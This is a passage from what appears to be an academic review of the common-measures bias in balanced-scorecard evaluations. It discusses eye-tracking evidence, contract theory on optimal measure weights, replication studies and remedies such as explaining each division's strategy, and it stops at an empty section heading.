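Chen, Jermias and Panggabean (2016), in *The Role of Visual Attention in the Managerial Judgment of Balanced‐Scorecard Performance*, used an eye-tracker with materials from an earlier scorecard experiment by Banker, Chang and Pizzini. Managers who knew a unit's strategy looked more at the measures linked to that strategy than at the others. The format of the strategy information made no significant difference. Managers who looked more at the linked measures were also more likely to make decisions that fitted their subordinates'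 strategic objectives.

This suggests that knowing what a measure is for directs people's attention better than a change of presentation does. That would support training, and the view that evaluators neglect unique measures because they don't see the point of them. It doesn't show that looking at the right measures caused the better decisions, because a manager who understood the strategy well would probably both look at the right measures and decide well. Measures linked to strategy also aren't necessarily unique, since repeat sales could be central to a division's strategy and appear on every scorecard.

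Kramer and Maas (2020), in *Selective Attention as a Determinant of Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluation*, looked for the same connection in another rating bias and didn't find it. Participants played a manager who had recommended for or against an employee's promotion and then had to rate that employee from a report in the style of a balanced scorecard. Those who had supported the promotion gave higher ratings than those who had opposed it, although both groups spent the same proportion of their time on favourable measures. That proportion was also unrelated to the rating each participant gave.

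The bias therefore seems to have arisen when people interpreted the figures, after they had read them. One experiment that finds no difference can't rule out a small one, and standing by an earlier recommendation differs from preferring common measures. Still, Kramer and Maas's result is a reason not to assume that people who underweight a measure failed to look at it.

Long looks are ambiguous too, since an evaluator may linger on a figure because it is persuasive, suspicious or baffling. Panggabean tracked the eyes of 66 accountants as they decided whether a company should extend a new strategy, and gave some of them a memo from a colleague who questioned the strategy's assumptions. Those given the memo spent longer on the measures they favoured, perhaps to check them against the criticism, although Panggabean had expected them to divide their time more evenly between those measures and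 the rest.

Looking time reveals a measure's weight only when that time is zero. If an evaluator never looks at the share of staff with database certification, its weight for that person is zero. If the evaluator looks at it for ten seconds, its weight could be anything. A familiar measure such as return on sales might take a second to read and decide the whole rating.

Attention can change without any change in motive, as another scorecard experiment shows. In *How accountability type influences information search processes and decision quality*, Dalla Via, Perego and van Rinsum (2018) asked 83 students how much a clothing retailer should invest in longer opening hours, based on pilot test results presented as a balanced scorecard. The best amount was €52,000. Van Rinsum (2020), in *How to improve project funding decisions*, reports that only 5% of the students found it when they expected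 to be assessed on the outcome alone. About 30% did when they also had a diagram of how the measures affected one another, and about 33% did when they had to justify their reasoning. Eye-tracking showed that students who had to justify their reasoning searched more thoroughly, while the diagram helped students go straight to the relevant figures with less effort. Saving effort plausibly explains the first group's poor result, but the diagram's success shows that knowing where to look also helps. The students made one investment decision and did not rate managers, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about unique measures.

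The order in which people look may be more informative than the time they spend. Król and Król (2019), in *Simple eye movement metrics can predict future decision making performance*, found that people who moved their eyes between pieces of information that earlier research had associated with bias were less likely to make good financial decisions later. On a pair of scorecards, an evaluator who relies on ease of comparison should look back and forth between the two divisions' results on the same measure. One who finds the unique measures hard to judge should look back and forth between a unique result and its target. One who is saving effort should skip the unique measures, and one who distrusts them should read them normally but give them little weight. If ratings followed the common measures even among evaluators who rarely looked from one scorecard to the other, ease of comparison could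 not be the main cause.

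## Is it a mistake to give common measures more weight, and what does it cost?

Favouring common measures is a mistake only if the unique measures deserve more weight than evaluators give them. Lipe and Salterio acknowledged in a 1998 working paper that there is no normative model for performance evaluation, meaning no agreed account of how an evaluator should combine the measures.

### What "bias" assumes

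The pattern is a bias only if the unique measures contain information that the common ones lack, and that information is worth the effort of using it. Whether it is a bias also depends on what the rating is for. An evaluator who wants to know which manager is more able may need different weights from one who wants both managers to work harder next year.

Slovic and MacPhillamy could at least show that their judges were inconsistent, because they made the same dimension common in some comparisons and unique in others. In Lipe and Salterio's study, return on sales was always common and the mystery-shopper rating was always unique, so participants may have given return on sales more weight because they thought it mattered more.

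An evaluator who ignores half of the measures the company chose is arguably not doing what the company asked. This objection is reasonable, but it only rules out weights close to zero, because a company that lists sixteen measures without weights hasn't told its evaluators how much each one should count.

### When a measure deserves any weight at all

Economists have a more demanding standard, which comes from the theory of pay. Bengt Holmstrom, who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on contracts, studied an owner who can't see how hard a worker tries. The owner sees a payoff x, which depends on both effort and luck, and may also see some other signal y. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved that using y in the contract can make both parties better off if and only if y is informative, meaning that x doesn't already contain everything y could reveal about effort.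 The signal is uninformative when the probability of seeing x and y together, given effort a, splits into two parts:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) h(x, a)

Effort appears only in the second part, next to x. Once the owner knows x, learning y gives no further clue about a.

In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's effort affects how long a machine is likely to run before it fails. The machine may also fail because of a component he doesn't look after. An owner who can find out which part failed should pay the repairman more for the same running time if the other component caused the failure.

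Even a very noisy signal is useful. Suppose the owner adds a small bonus b that depends on the signal y. The extra motivation grows in proportion to b, while the burden of added risk on the worker grows roughly with b², so the motivation effect is larger when b is small enough.

On a scorecard, x can stand for the common measures and y for the unique ones. An evaluator would then be right to ignore WorkWear's referrals only if they added no information to the common measures. That seems unlikely for a leading measure, because customers who receive their orders late this year may not leave until next year. Economists have used the principle to criticise real contracts in much the same way. According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, researchers have tested whether chief executives' pay is efficient by looking for informative signals that the executives' contracts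 leave out.

Holmstrom limited his result to signals that take no time or money to obtain and use, but an evaluator has to spend time on every measure. He also cautioned that the result may fail if the firm considers only simple contracts, such as a fixed salary plus a share of the payoff. The theorem does not establish how valuable a signal is, and Holmstrom noted that the value may occasionally be negligible.

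He also pointed out that an owner can save money by looking at y only when x is bad, and that the savings may outweigh the lost information. An evaluator could likewise read the common measures first and turn to the unique ones only if the common ones look poor. Every result in Lipe and Salterio's case beat its target, so an evaluator who followed this rule would never have looked at the unique measures. We can't tell from the ratings whether any participants did this, but it would have been a fairly sensible way to save effort.

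Sometimes it is best to ignore informative measures even when they are free. Camboni and Porcellacchia (2022), in *Monitoring Team Members*, consider a firm whose workers depend on one another. A worker who is offered a bonus for the team's result has less reason to try if they expect their colleagues to slack. Camboni and Porcellacchia found that the firm typically does better by paying some workers for their individual performance alone, although the team's result also contains information about their effort. This doesn't justify neglecting unique measures, because the study is about pay within teams and the neglected measure is the one the workers share.

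### Why comparison can justify more weight

Rajiv Banker and Srikant Datar showed in 1989 that the best weight for a measure rises with its sensitivity, or how strongly it responds to the manager's work, and with its precision, or how little it varies for other reasons. If the errors in different measures are independent, the best weight is proportional to sensitivity divided by error variance, which is the variance due to those other reasons. A measure that responds twice as strongly then deserves twice the weight, and one with twice the error variance deserves half.

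According to *Aggregation and Measurement Errors in Performance Evaluation* (2004), in the standard linear model of pay the best proxy for a worker's effort is the generalised least squares estimate, which a statistician would also use to estimate performance. It is a weighted average that gives more weight to precise observations and accounts for correlations between their errors.

Common measures can be more precise than unique ones because they allow relative performance evaluation, which means judging people against others who faced the same conditions. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1981) argued that such comparisons help only by providing information, since competition between workers has no value in itself in his model. For example, WorkWear and RadWear both sell clothes, so a bad year for clothing should reduce sales growth at both, but the difference between their growth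 figures still shows which did better. Comparing WorkWear's referrals with RadWear's shopper rating doesn't account for shared conditions in this way, because a problem that reduces referrals may not affect mystery shoppers' ratings.

A numerical example shows how much this matters. Suppose that ability varies among managers with a variance of 1, so the difference in ability between two managers has a variance of 2. One extra unit of ability raises each division's common and unique results by one unit. Each result also contains a market shock with a variance of 1 and a random error with a variance of 1. Both divisions face the same shock s on the common measures:

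C_W = A_W + s + e_W

C_R = A_R + s + e_R

Here C_W is WorkWear's common result, A_W its manager's ability and e_W the random error, and likewise for RadWear. Subtracting one common result from the other cancels the shared shock s, so the only noise left is the two random errors, with a total variance of 2. The unique measures face separate shocks, so the difference between the unique results contains two shocks and two errors, with a total variance of 4. A division's common result is more precise than its unique one only when we compare the two divisions.

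The precision of an estimate is one divided by its variance, and the precisions of independent pieces of evidence add. The evaluator starts with a precision of 1/2, because ability has a variance of 2. The common measures add 1/2 and the unique ones add 1/4, for a total of 1.25, so the remaining variance is 1/1.25, or 0.8. The best weight on each kind of measure is its share of the total precision, which is 0.4 for the common measures and 0.2 for the unique ones.

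An ideal evaluator would therefore give the common measures twice as much weight as the unique ones here, so a researcher who saw that ratio in the ratings would be wrong to call it a bias. Ignoring the unique measures would raise the variance from 0.8 to 1.

The balance changes if the unique measures are more accurate:

| Error variance of the unique measures | Best weight on common | Best weight on unique | Variance left with the best weights | Variance left with equal weights | Variance left with common only |
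|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 1 |

In the bottom row, the unique measures should get four times the weight of the common ones, and ignoring them triples the remaining variance. If abilities and errors follow a normal distribution, ignoring the unique measures also raises the chance that the evaluator ranks the wrong manager first. That chance rises from 22% to 25% with an error variance of 4, and from 13% to 25% with an error variance of 0.5.

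The bottom row is plausible. National Insurance's auditors checked whether underwriters' new policies met the company's criteria, and a bad year for claims has little effect on the results of those checks.

The equal-weights column is for an evaluator who doesn't know how accurate the unique measures are. Equal weights are not much worse than the best weights in the first two rows, and they are better than ignoring the unique measures in all three. Ignoring the unique measures is better than equal weights only when the unique measures' error variance exceeds 6, three times that of the common measures.

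The example assumes that the errors in the two kinds of measure are independent. Suppose instead that the unique comparison repeated the common one with extra noise of variance 2. Its error variance would still be 4, but its best weight would be zero, because an evaluator who knew the common result would learn nothing from it. Under Holmstrom's condition, then, anyone defending a zero weight has to argue that the unique measures are redundant, because noise alone does not justify ignoring them.

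Shared shocks also can't justify extra weight on common measures when the evaluator has seen only one division. Someone who rates WorkWear's manager before opening RadWear's scorecard can't use RadWear's results to remove the shared shock, so the common and unique results both have an error variance of 2 and deserve the same weight. If Lipe and Salterio's participants favoured common measures in their first rating as well as their second, shared shocks would not justify the extra weight in the first. If head office adjusts every target for market conditions at the end of the year, the adjustment removes most of the shock from the unique measures, and the common ones lose their advantage.

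An evaluator who was filtering out the market would rate WorkWear's manager lower when RadWear did well on the common measure, because RadWear's success suggests that the market was easy. In the example, the best estimate of the ability of WorkWear's manager from both scorecards rises by 0.29 for each unit of WorkWear's common result and falls by 0.11 for each unit of RadWear's. An evaluator who merely finds return on sales easier to read has no reason to mark WorkWear's manager down for RadWear's success. Both evaluators might produce the same gap between the managers' ratings, so a researcher would have to look at each rating separately to distinguish them.

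Companies might even benefit from using more common measures. *On the Use of Customized vs. Standardized Performance Measures* (Arya, Glover and colleagues, 2005) gives theoretical reasons why standardised measures can be better than ones customised for each unit, although customised measures can reflect a unit's own strategy. These reasons concern which measures to put on a scorecard, so they don't justify disregarding measures already there, unless the evaluator has good reason to think the company chose badly.

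### What managers do when nobody rewards a measure

Ignoring unique measures makes judgements of past performance less accurate. It can also do harm if managers learn which measures count and adjust their work. Multitask theory, which Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom developed in 1991 and Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie extended in 1994, is about workers who divide their effort among several tasks.

Suppose a manager puts effort e_c into work that shows up in the common measures and e_u into work that shows up in the unique ones. Both kinds are equally valuable, so the company gains e_c + e_u. The effort costs the manager (e_c² + e_u²)/2, which means that each extra unit is harder than the last. If the bonus pays w_c per unit of the first and w_u per unit of the second, the manager maximises:

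w_c e_c + w_u e_u − (e_c² + e_u²)/2

The manager adds effort to each task until another unit costs as much as it pays, so e_c = w_c and e_u = w_u. If the common and unique measures each have a weight of 1, the manager puts one unit of effort into each task, producing a value of 2 at a cost of 1, for a surplus of 1. If the weight on the unique measures drops to 0, the manager does only the work behind the common measures, producing a value of 1 at a cost of 0.5. The surplus falls by half, to 0.5.

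Halving the weight on the unique measure loses only a quarter as much surplus as removing it, because the loss from underweighting is (1 − w_u)²/2. With a weight of 1 on the common measure and 0.5 on the unique one, the surplus is 0.875. It therefore matters whether evaluators ignore unique measures or merely discount them, which Lipe and Salterio's experiment was probably too small to determine.

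The loss also depends on how much the neglected work is worth. If e_u is worth twice as much to the company as e_c, the best weights are 1 and 2, which give a surplus of 2.5. Weights of 1 and 0 still give a surplus of only 0.5, so the company loses 80% of the possible surplus. If Kaplan and Norton are right that the unique measures track what a unit's strategy depends on, underweighting them could cause this kind of loss.

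*Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard* (Budde, 2007) applies the theory directly to scorecards. Budde calls a scorecard balanced if no action can change one measure without also changing another measure or the company's value. He calls it minimal if no measure's response to the manager's actions can be worked out from the other measures. When a scorecard is balanced and the manager doesn't mind risk, a suitably weighted sum of the measures can bring about the best possible effort. If the scorecard is also minimal, every measure needs a nonzero weight to achieve this.

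Budde's analysis gives evaluators a larger role, because a company can put a measure into a formal contract only if an outsider, such as a court, could verify it. Accounting standards make financial measures verifiable, but many non-financial measures depend on surveys and similar procedures. The company can still reward performance on those measures through subjective evaluation if it cares enough about the future to keep its promises. If evaluators ignore them, the subjective rating adds little where the company most needs it. Some of these measures, such as customer satisfaction, will be common, but many will be unique.

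### What the simple example leaves out

Real managers dislike risk, and a bonus tied to a noisy measure exposes them to it. In a standard version of this problem, which Neubert and Schöndube-Pirchegger (2025), in *Costs and benefits of discretion in performance evaluation and patterns of bias*, use as a benchmark, the best weight for a task worth 1 per unit of effort is:

w = 1/(1 + rσ²)

Here r is the manager's aversion to risk and σ² is the error variance of the measure. Suppose rσ² is 1 for the common measures and 2 for the unique ones, in line with the 2 to 1 ratio of error variances in the earlier example. The best weights are then 1/2 for the common measures and 1/3 for the unique ones. Ignoring the unique measures reduces the surplus from 0.42 to 0.25, a loss of about 40%. So risk justifies some extra weight on the common measures. It also reduces the loss from ignoring the unique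 ones, but that loss is still large.

Gaming has a similar effect. Suppose RadWear's staff can raise the mystery-shopper rating either by serving customers better or by learning to spot the shoppers, and a unit of each takes the same effort and raises the rating equally. A weight of w then produces w units of good service and w units of shopper-spotting, which is worth nothing. The net gain is w − w², which is highest when w is 0.5, so an evaluator would be right to halve the weight on the shopper rating. People can game common measures too, for instance by running pointless courses to increase training hours, so gaming justifies favouring common measures only where they are harder to manipulate.

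The last omission is that the simple example treats the two kinds of effort as separate. A manager has only so many hours, and work on one task can make the other more tiring, which makes the bias more harmful. Adding e_c e_u/2 to the cost of effort represents this. Suppose the manager, perhaps out of professional pride, cares about the unique tasks as much as if they carried a weight of 0.5. With no reward for the common measures, the manager would put 0.5 units into the unique tasks. If head office then rewards the common measures with a weight of 1, the manager puts 1 unit into the common tasks and stops working on the unique ones.

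Managers may not know how evaluators weight the measures, and if they don't, they can't respond in this way. They are most likely to find out when the same person rates them year after year.

### When the evaluator gains from distorting a rating

Evaluators may know the right weights and still not use them. In Neubert and Schöndube-Pirchegger's model, a supervisor observes a private signal m, which equals the employee's effort plus noise, and writes a report y that determines the employee's pay. The supervisor may add a distortion to the signal, but finds it costly to put together a convincing false report and dislikes departing from the effort ê that she expected. Once she has seen the signal, her best report is:

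y = (m + 2ψê − v)/(1 + 2ψ)

Here ψ is how much the supervisor dislikes departing from her expectation, and v is how much pay rises with the report. She marks the employee down a little to save money (the −v term) and pulls the report towards what she expected. If ψ is 0.5, a signal that is one point better raises the report by only half a point. The employee foresees this and works less, and the company does worse than it would with an objective measure. Supervisors in large companies rarely pay bonuses with their own money, so the marking down may be less common than the pull towards expectations.

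The model has only one signal, so it doesn't include a choice between common and unique measures. But its logic applies to the scorecard, because a supervisor who chooses weights at the end of the year can no longer affect what the manager did during it. She then has little reason to reward the work behind the unique measures, even if she would have promised to do so at the start of the year. Neubert and Schöndube-Pirchegger found that a supervisor who can commit in advance to how she will distort the report will rate generously, and that subjective evaluation can then work better than objective measurement if employees value a generous rating strongly enough.

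## Does the finding hold up when the experiment is repeated?

Most researchers who reused Lipe and Salterio's method tested ways to reduce the bias. A few tested whether the bias would appear again, or whether it would appear in people who knew the scorecard well. Their participants generally responded to unique measures, so the claim that evaluators ignore such measures looks too strong. It is much less clear whether evaluators give unique measures as much weight as common ones.

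### Larger differences and missed targets

Gagne and colleagues kept Lipe and Salterio's two clothing divisions, their measures and their 100-point scale, but changed how far the divisions' results were from target. A favourable set of measures now beat its targets by 20%, and an unfavourable set missed them by 20%. The gap between good and bad results was therefore 40 percentage points, about ten times as large as in the original experiment.

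They wanted some results to fall below target because people often judge managers by whether they met their targets, and both managers in Lipe and Salterio's experiment had met all of theirs.

The participants were 24 MBA students and 16 final-year accounting students, two of whom gave unusable answers. Beforehand, they read Kaplan and Norton's 1992 article, discussed the scorecard and practised building one. Nobody mentioned the distinction between common and unique measures. Each participant then saw one of four versions of the results and rated the two managers in turn. The table gives the average ratings, with the two divisions combined.

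| | Unique measures above target | Unique measures below target | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common measures above target | 91.0 | 70.2 | 80.6 |
| Common measures below target | 75.0 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| Average | 83.0 | 69.5 | |

Good results on the unique measures raised the average rating by 13.5 points (p = .004), and good results on the common measures raised it by 8.7 (p = .056). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the measures had no effect. Gagne and colleagues concluded that their study "refutes" the claim that evaluators disregard unique measures. It does show that evaluators sometimes use unique measures.

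The ratings are also weak evidence that participants were not simply adding up the results. A manager who missed half the targets scored 16 to 21 points less than one who met them all, but missing the other half lowered the score by only another 1 to 6 points. If each measure had a fixed weight, missing a set of measures should have lowered the score by the same amount whether or not the manager met the other set. The pattern could be due to chance (p = .103), but we would expect it if evaluators asked whether a manager had met all the targets and gave similarly low ratings to anyone who hadn't.

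### Did the unique measures count for more?

Gagne and colleagues reported no evidence that their participants underweighted unique measures. The unique measures had a larger effect than the common ones, but the experiment was too small to show which kind counted for more.

The p-value for the common measures was .056, just above the usual cut-off of .05. Gagne and colleagues counted the effect as significant, which is defensible because they had predicted its direction and could therefore use a one-tailed test, which halves the p-value.

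Two versions test directly for bias, because their common and unique measures point in opposite directions. In these, managers who did well only on the unique measures averaged 75.0, and those who did well only on the common measures averaged 70.2. This 4.8-point lead is the opposite of a common-measures bias. However, the error figures that Gagne and colleagues published imply a standard error of about 6.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 points in favour of the common measures to 17 in favour of the unique ones. If the common measures did have an 8-point lead, they would count about twice as much as the unique ones.

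With the same spread of ratings, an experiment would need about 208 people to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a bias of two to one. Gagne and colleagues had 38. Their estimates were also noisier because they had to compare ratings from different people, some of whom rate more generously than others. In Lipe and Salterio's design, each participant gives two ratings, so a researcher can subtract one from the other to remove the effect of that person's generosity.

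### Two divisions with the same results

The experiment also differed from the original in that RadWear and WorkWear performed equally in every version, which matters more than the experiment's size. If RadWear beat its common targets by 20% and missed its unique ones by 20%, so did WorkWear. In the version that Gagne and colleagues printed, both divisions had a return on sales of 29% against a target of 24% and a customer satisfaction score of 100 against a target of 83.

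An evaluator who compared the two divisions on the common measures would therefore have found eight ties. The experiment tests how people react when a manager meets or misses targets. It can't show how they weigh the measures when one division is ahead on some and behind on others. If people favour common measures because those measures are easy to compare, the design removed the comparison that would have caused the bias.

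The size of the effects gives some support to this explanation. Dividing each effect by the 40-point difference in results gives a weight of 0.34 rating points per percentage point for the unique measures and 0.22 for the common ones. We can use these weights to estimate what Lipe and Salterio would have found if their participants had weighted the measures the same way.

- The unique measures would have shifted the gap between the two managers' ratings by 2.8 points. If the gap again has a standard deviation of 12 points across participants, 58 people would reveal an effect of this size only about one time in seven. The original null result therefore doesn't conflict with the later finding that evaluators use unique measures.
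- The common measures would have shifted the gap by only 1.8 points, which would be even harder to detect. Yet Lipe and Salterio did detect an effect of the common measures. With the same standard deviation, the effect they observed must have been at least 6.3 points, or a weight of about 0.77. Even if the standard deviation were only 6 points, the weight would have to be about 0.38.

The common measures seem to have had more influence, per percentage point, when the two divisions differed on them. Evaluators may have compared the divisions with each other, which would explain this. Chance may also have inflated the original effect, or evaluators may react strongly to the first few points above a target and weakly to the rest.

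Gagne and colleagues thought that the disagreement with Lipe and Salterio came from the larger differences, the missed targets or both, but acknowledged that they could not tell which. The identical divisions or the classroom preparation could also explain the disagreement. An experimenter could test the role of comparison by keeping the 20% differences but letting one division do better than the other.

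Differences this large also make the scorecards rather strange. In the printed version, RadWear's customers are perfectly satisfied, but its mystery shoppers give it 66 against a target of 82. WorkWear's customers are also perfectly satisfied, but it fills only 64% of orders within a week against a target of 80%. An evaluator might take the late orders as a warning about next year, or might doubt the satisfaction survey. Participants agreed on average that the materials were clear and the measures understandable, but this doesn't show how they interpreted such combinations. They also reported how much they had relied on each measure, which would have helped, but Gagne and colleagues did not publish those answers.

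### Evaluators who have studied the scorecard

William Dilla and Paul Steinbart published a more informative experiment in 2005. Their participants were undergraduates in accounting and information systems who had learned in class how to design balanced scorecards. The students used both common and unique measures but gave the common ones more weight when they rated managers' performance and when they allocated bonuses.

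This result suggests a bias weaker than the one Lipe and Salterio described, and one that would do less damage to managers' incentives.

Dilla and Steinbart attributed the use of unique measures to the students' training. However, they had no untrained group, so they relied on a comparison with earlier experiments, whose participants differed in other ways. They acknowledged that their results might differ from earlier ones because their participants were undergraduates, not MBA students. *Preventing Bias in the Balanced Scorecard Implementation for Performance Assessment*, a review that draws on their work, describes the bias as decreasing but still present. The evidence that the bias is still present is stronger than the evidence that it is decreasing. To show a decrease, an experiment would have to train a randomly chosen half of the participants and give both halves the same scorecards.

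The largest of these experiments is reported in Grevinga's (2013) master's thesis at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, *Common Measure Bias in the Balanced Scorecard*. In it, 207 undergraduates evaluated two divisional managers on scorecards with eight common and eight unique measures. The students had learned how to use and design a scorecard but had less work experience than the MBA students in most earlier studies. Both kinds of measure affected their ratings, and Grevinga concluded that knowledgeable evaluators showed no common-measures bias.

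That conclusion doesn't follow from the fact that both kinds of measure had an effect, since Dilla and Steinbart's students also used both kinds and still favoured the common ones. Grevinga also found that having evaluators judge the measures separately reduced the bias and drew more attention to the unique measures, which suggests there was a bias to reduce. The two findings fit together more easily if her students used the unique measures but gave them too little weight when they rated in the ordinary way.

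Her students had both scorecard training and little work experience, like Dilla and Steinbart's, so we can't tell from either experiment which of the two made them attend to unique measures. Two Indonesian experiments combined scorecard knowledge with a different scoring procedure. Octavia, in *Studi Ekserimental*, found that knowledge significantly reduced the bias, while Unani, in *Studi Eksperimental*, found no significant effect. Small experiments can easily produce different results like these by chance, even when the true effect is the same in both.

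### Students and experienced managers

Students don't usually evaluate company divisions, so it matters whether experienced managers behave the same way. Rich, who worked at IBM, is one of the few researchers to have tested experienced managers on a scorecard. The managers in her study had to make comparative decisions and were unlikely to use all the available measures. Their decisions also didn't always follow from the factors they had considered important at the start. Weiler's students showed a similar mismatch between what they said mattered and how they rated.

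Rich's experiment supports the idea that real managers use scorecards selectively, and suggests that we shouldn't rely on their own accounts of how they weigh the measures. But she did not report whether the measures they neglected were common or unique, so her results are not a replication of Lipe and Salterio's. Managers who skipped half the common measures and half the unique ones would be selective without having a common-measures bias.

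There is little evidence on how experience affects the bias, and the findings vary with the type of experience. Weiler reports that Krumwiede and colleagues found in 2013 that participants with significant experience of evaluating staff were less likely to show the bias. Kaskey (2013), in *A Comparative Study of Accounting Education and Experience on Common Measure Bias*, found that managers with accounting education or experience put no more emphasis on common measures than managers without it.

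These results are compatible. Someone who has evaluated many people may have seen good results turn poor a year later, and so learned to look for early warnings. An accountant may have spent the same years becoming familiar with financial figures. But if familiarity with accounting were a major cause of the bias, Kaskey should have found a stronger bias among the accountants. Kaskey's result is therefore some evidence against Weiler's suspicion that his students favoured measures they knew from their accounting courses.

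Even an experiment with experienced managers would leave out much of what happens in a company. Someone at head office may rate the same division for several years, know its manager personally and have helped choose its measures. Participants in these experiments learn about the company from a short description and face no consequences from their ratings. In a 2012 reply to Salterio and other commentators, Kaplan made a related complaint that academic commentary on the scorecard often ignores its role in carrying out strategy. An executive who helped WorkWear plan its catalogue would probably care more about catalogue errors than a student would. But the executive may also have 30 other scorecards to read, or be friendly with the manager, so we can't assume that the bias is smaller in practice.

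### One clothing company, many times over

Lipe and Salterio, Gagne and colleagues, and Weiler all used clothing companies with divisions called RadWear and WorkWear. Reusing a case makes experiments easier to compare, but it also repeats the case's peculiarities. If its unique measures happen to be less important or harder to understand than its common ones, participants will give them less weight each time, and an effect of those particular measures will look like a general fact about evaluators.

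Lipe and Salterio's case has only 24 measures, and a different set might have produced different ratings. More participants would not solve this problem, because significance tests allow for the chance that another group of students might have rated differently, but not for the effect of choosing other measures. One of RadWear's measures, the share of its stores with computers, made more sense to track in 2000 than it would now.

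A better replication would use several companies in different industries and make each measure common for some participants and unique for others, as Slovic and MacPhillamy did with their test scores.

The published record may also be unrepresentative. Someone testing a remedy needs a comparison group that shows the bias, because otherwise there is nothing to reduce. If the comparison group shows no bias, the researcher may never publish the experiment. Published tests of remedies would then make the bias look more reliable than it is. Weiler found the bias again in 2020. Humphreys and Trotman (2011), in *The Effect of Strategy Information on Performance Evaluation Judgments*, also found it when only some of the measures were linked to strategy, which agreed with Banker and colleagues' 2004 finding. These experiments are evidence for the bias, but we don't know how many others researchers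 abandoned.

Selection could also favor contradictory results, because journal editors find a contradiction of a well-known, surprising result more interesting than another confirmation. Gagne and colleagues' article might have been harder to publish if its 38 students had also ignored the unique measures. Nobody has measured how large either effect is, and there are too few plain replications for the usual statistical checks for missing studies to be much use.

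Looking back after 12 years, Salterio (2012) argued in *Balancing the scorecard through academic accounting research* that accounting researchers had relied on psychology that led them to treat the scorecard as a problem to "debias". He wished they had asked how accounting information could take advantage of what people are good at, and he thought they had lost an opportunity to influence how the scorecard developed.

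His criticism is about usefulness, but the same focus may also have weakened the evidence. A researcher who takes the bias for granted and moves on to remedies has little reason to run a large, plain replication or to estimate how much weight evaluators give each kind of measure. As a result, we know more about which remedies produced a significant change in particular groups of students than about how large the bias is without a remedy.

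Weiler's dissertation appears to be the most recent replication, and there seems to be no meta-analysis, a study that statistically combines the results of many experiments. *Mapping Two Decades of Performance Management and Balanced Scorecard Research (2004–2024)* (Blahová, Palka and colleagues, 2025) surveys trends and gaps in the wider field but does not combine experimental results in this way. A useful meta-analysis would estimate the difference between the two weights in each experiment, and would separate experiments in which the divisions differed on the common measures from those in which they tied, like Gagne and colleagues'. It would need the average rating for each version of the results, not just a count of significant findings.

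## Does better information or a different scoring procedure reduce the bias?

A company can try to reduce the common-measures bias without retraining or monitoring its evaluators. It can explain each division's strategy, have evaluators score each measure separately and combine the scores with a formula, or change how the scorecard looks. Explaining the strategy removed the bias in one experimental condition, where every measure on the scorecard was linked to the strategy. Separate scoring makes unique measures count, but largely because the formula leaves evaluators little choice.

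### Explaining the strategy

The students in Lipe and Salterio's study read a description of each division's strategy and still favoured the common measures. Banker, Chang and Pizzini (2004), in *Judgmental Effects of Performance Measures Linked to Strategy*, tested whether more detail would reduce this bias. Participants rated business-unit managers on scorecards where only some measures were strategically linked, meaning they tracked what the unit was trying to achieve.

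Banker and colleagues found that participants gave measures linked to strategy more weight than unlinked ones only if they had detailed information about the units' strategies. Participants with that information also relied more on linked measures than on common ones, while those without it relied more on common ones. The researchers still confirmed Lipe and Salterio's finding that evaluators rely more on common measures than on unique ones.

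These results are compatible because a unique measure may or may not be linked to the strategy. Suppose evaluators who know the strategy give a weight of 0.8 to linked unique measures, 0.1 to unlinked unique measures and 0.6 to common measures. The linked unique measures count for more than the common ones, but unique measures overall average 0.45, so a common-measures bias remains.

All the managers in this experiment beat their targets, as Kaplan, Petersen and Samuels point out in *An examination of the effect of positive and negative performance*. (This is Steven Kaplan, not the Robert Kaplan who introduced the scorecard.) Evaluators may behave differently when some results are bad, as they were in Gagne and colleagues' experiment.

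Humphreys and Trotman then ran two experiments that separated the link from the information. In some conditions every measure was linked to the strategy, and in others only some were. They also varied whether the evaluators received information about the strategy. The bias disappeared in only one combination:

| | Evaluators have the strategy information | Evaluators don't have it |
|---|---|---|
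| Every measure is linked | No common-measures bias | Common-measures bias |
| Only some measures are linked | Common-measures bias | Common measures outweigh linked ones (Banker and colleagues) |

The top right cell shows that choosing measures well isn't enough. WorkWear's referrals may be central to its strategy, but an evaluator who doesn't know the strategy can't tell. The bottom left cell shows that explaining the strategy isn't enough either if the scorecard also contains measures that have little to do with it.

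The bias in the bottom left cell may be partly reasonable. An evaluator who knows that RadWear competes on fashion has good reason to ignore the share of its stores with computers. If the company's unlinked measures are mostly unique, sensible evaluators will give unique measures less weight on average. Comparing only the unlinked measures would show whether this explains the bias. Evaluators who discount a measure because it is irrelevant should discount unlinked common measures as much as unlinked unique ones. If they still give weight to the unlinked common ones, they favour common measures for some other reason.

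The result in the top left cell supports the idea that evaluators neglect unique measures because they can't judge how much those measures matter. Targets don't show whether WorkWear's referrals matter more than RadWear's mystery-shopper rating, but knowing the strategy helps evaluators decide. That knowledge doesn't make the two measures easier to compare directly, so the bias should have remained if ease of comparison were the whole cause. It may have remained but been too weak for the experiments to detect.

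Kaplan and Norton recommended that every measure belong to a chain of cause and effect, which is the case in the top row of the table. But Kaplan, Petersen and Samuels write that many firms' scorecards mix linked and unlinked measures. Explaining the strategy to evaluators at those firms would probably leave some of the bias in place.

A strategy map is a diagram of how results on some measures are supposed to lead to results on others, and eventually to the company's goals. In *The judgmental effects of strategy maps in balanced scorecard performance evaluations*, Banker, Chang and Pizzini found that participants who received a strategy map relied more on measures linked to strategy. They suggest that the map makes the scorecard less mentally demanding.

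In *An experiment in the usefulness of a strategy map*, participants made 24 decisions over two rounds of a business simulation, and those with a map did no better than those without one. The study suggests that a map would be more useful with extra detail, such as how strongly the measures are correlated, or with instructions for using it.

The two experiments measured different things. A map can make evaluators follow the company's strategy more closely when they rate managers, without helping anyone decide what the company should do next. The value of relying on linked measures also depends on how good the strategy is. If WorkWear is wrong to think that referrals drive its growth, an evaluator who gives referrals a lot of weight will reward the wrong work.

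### Scoring each measure separately

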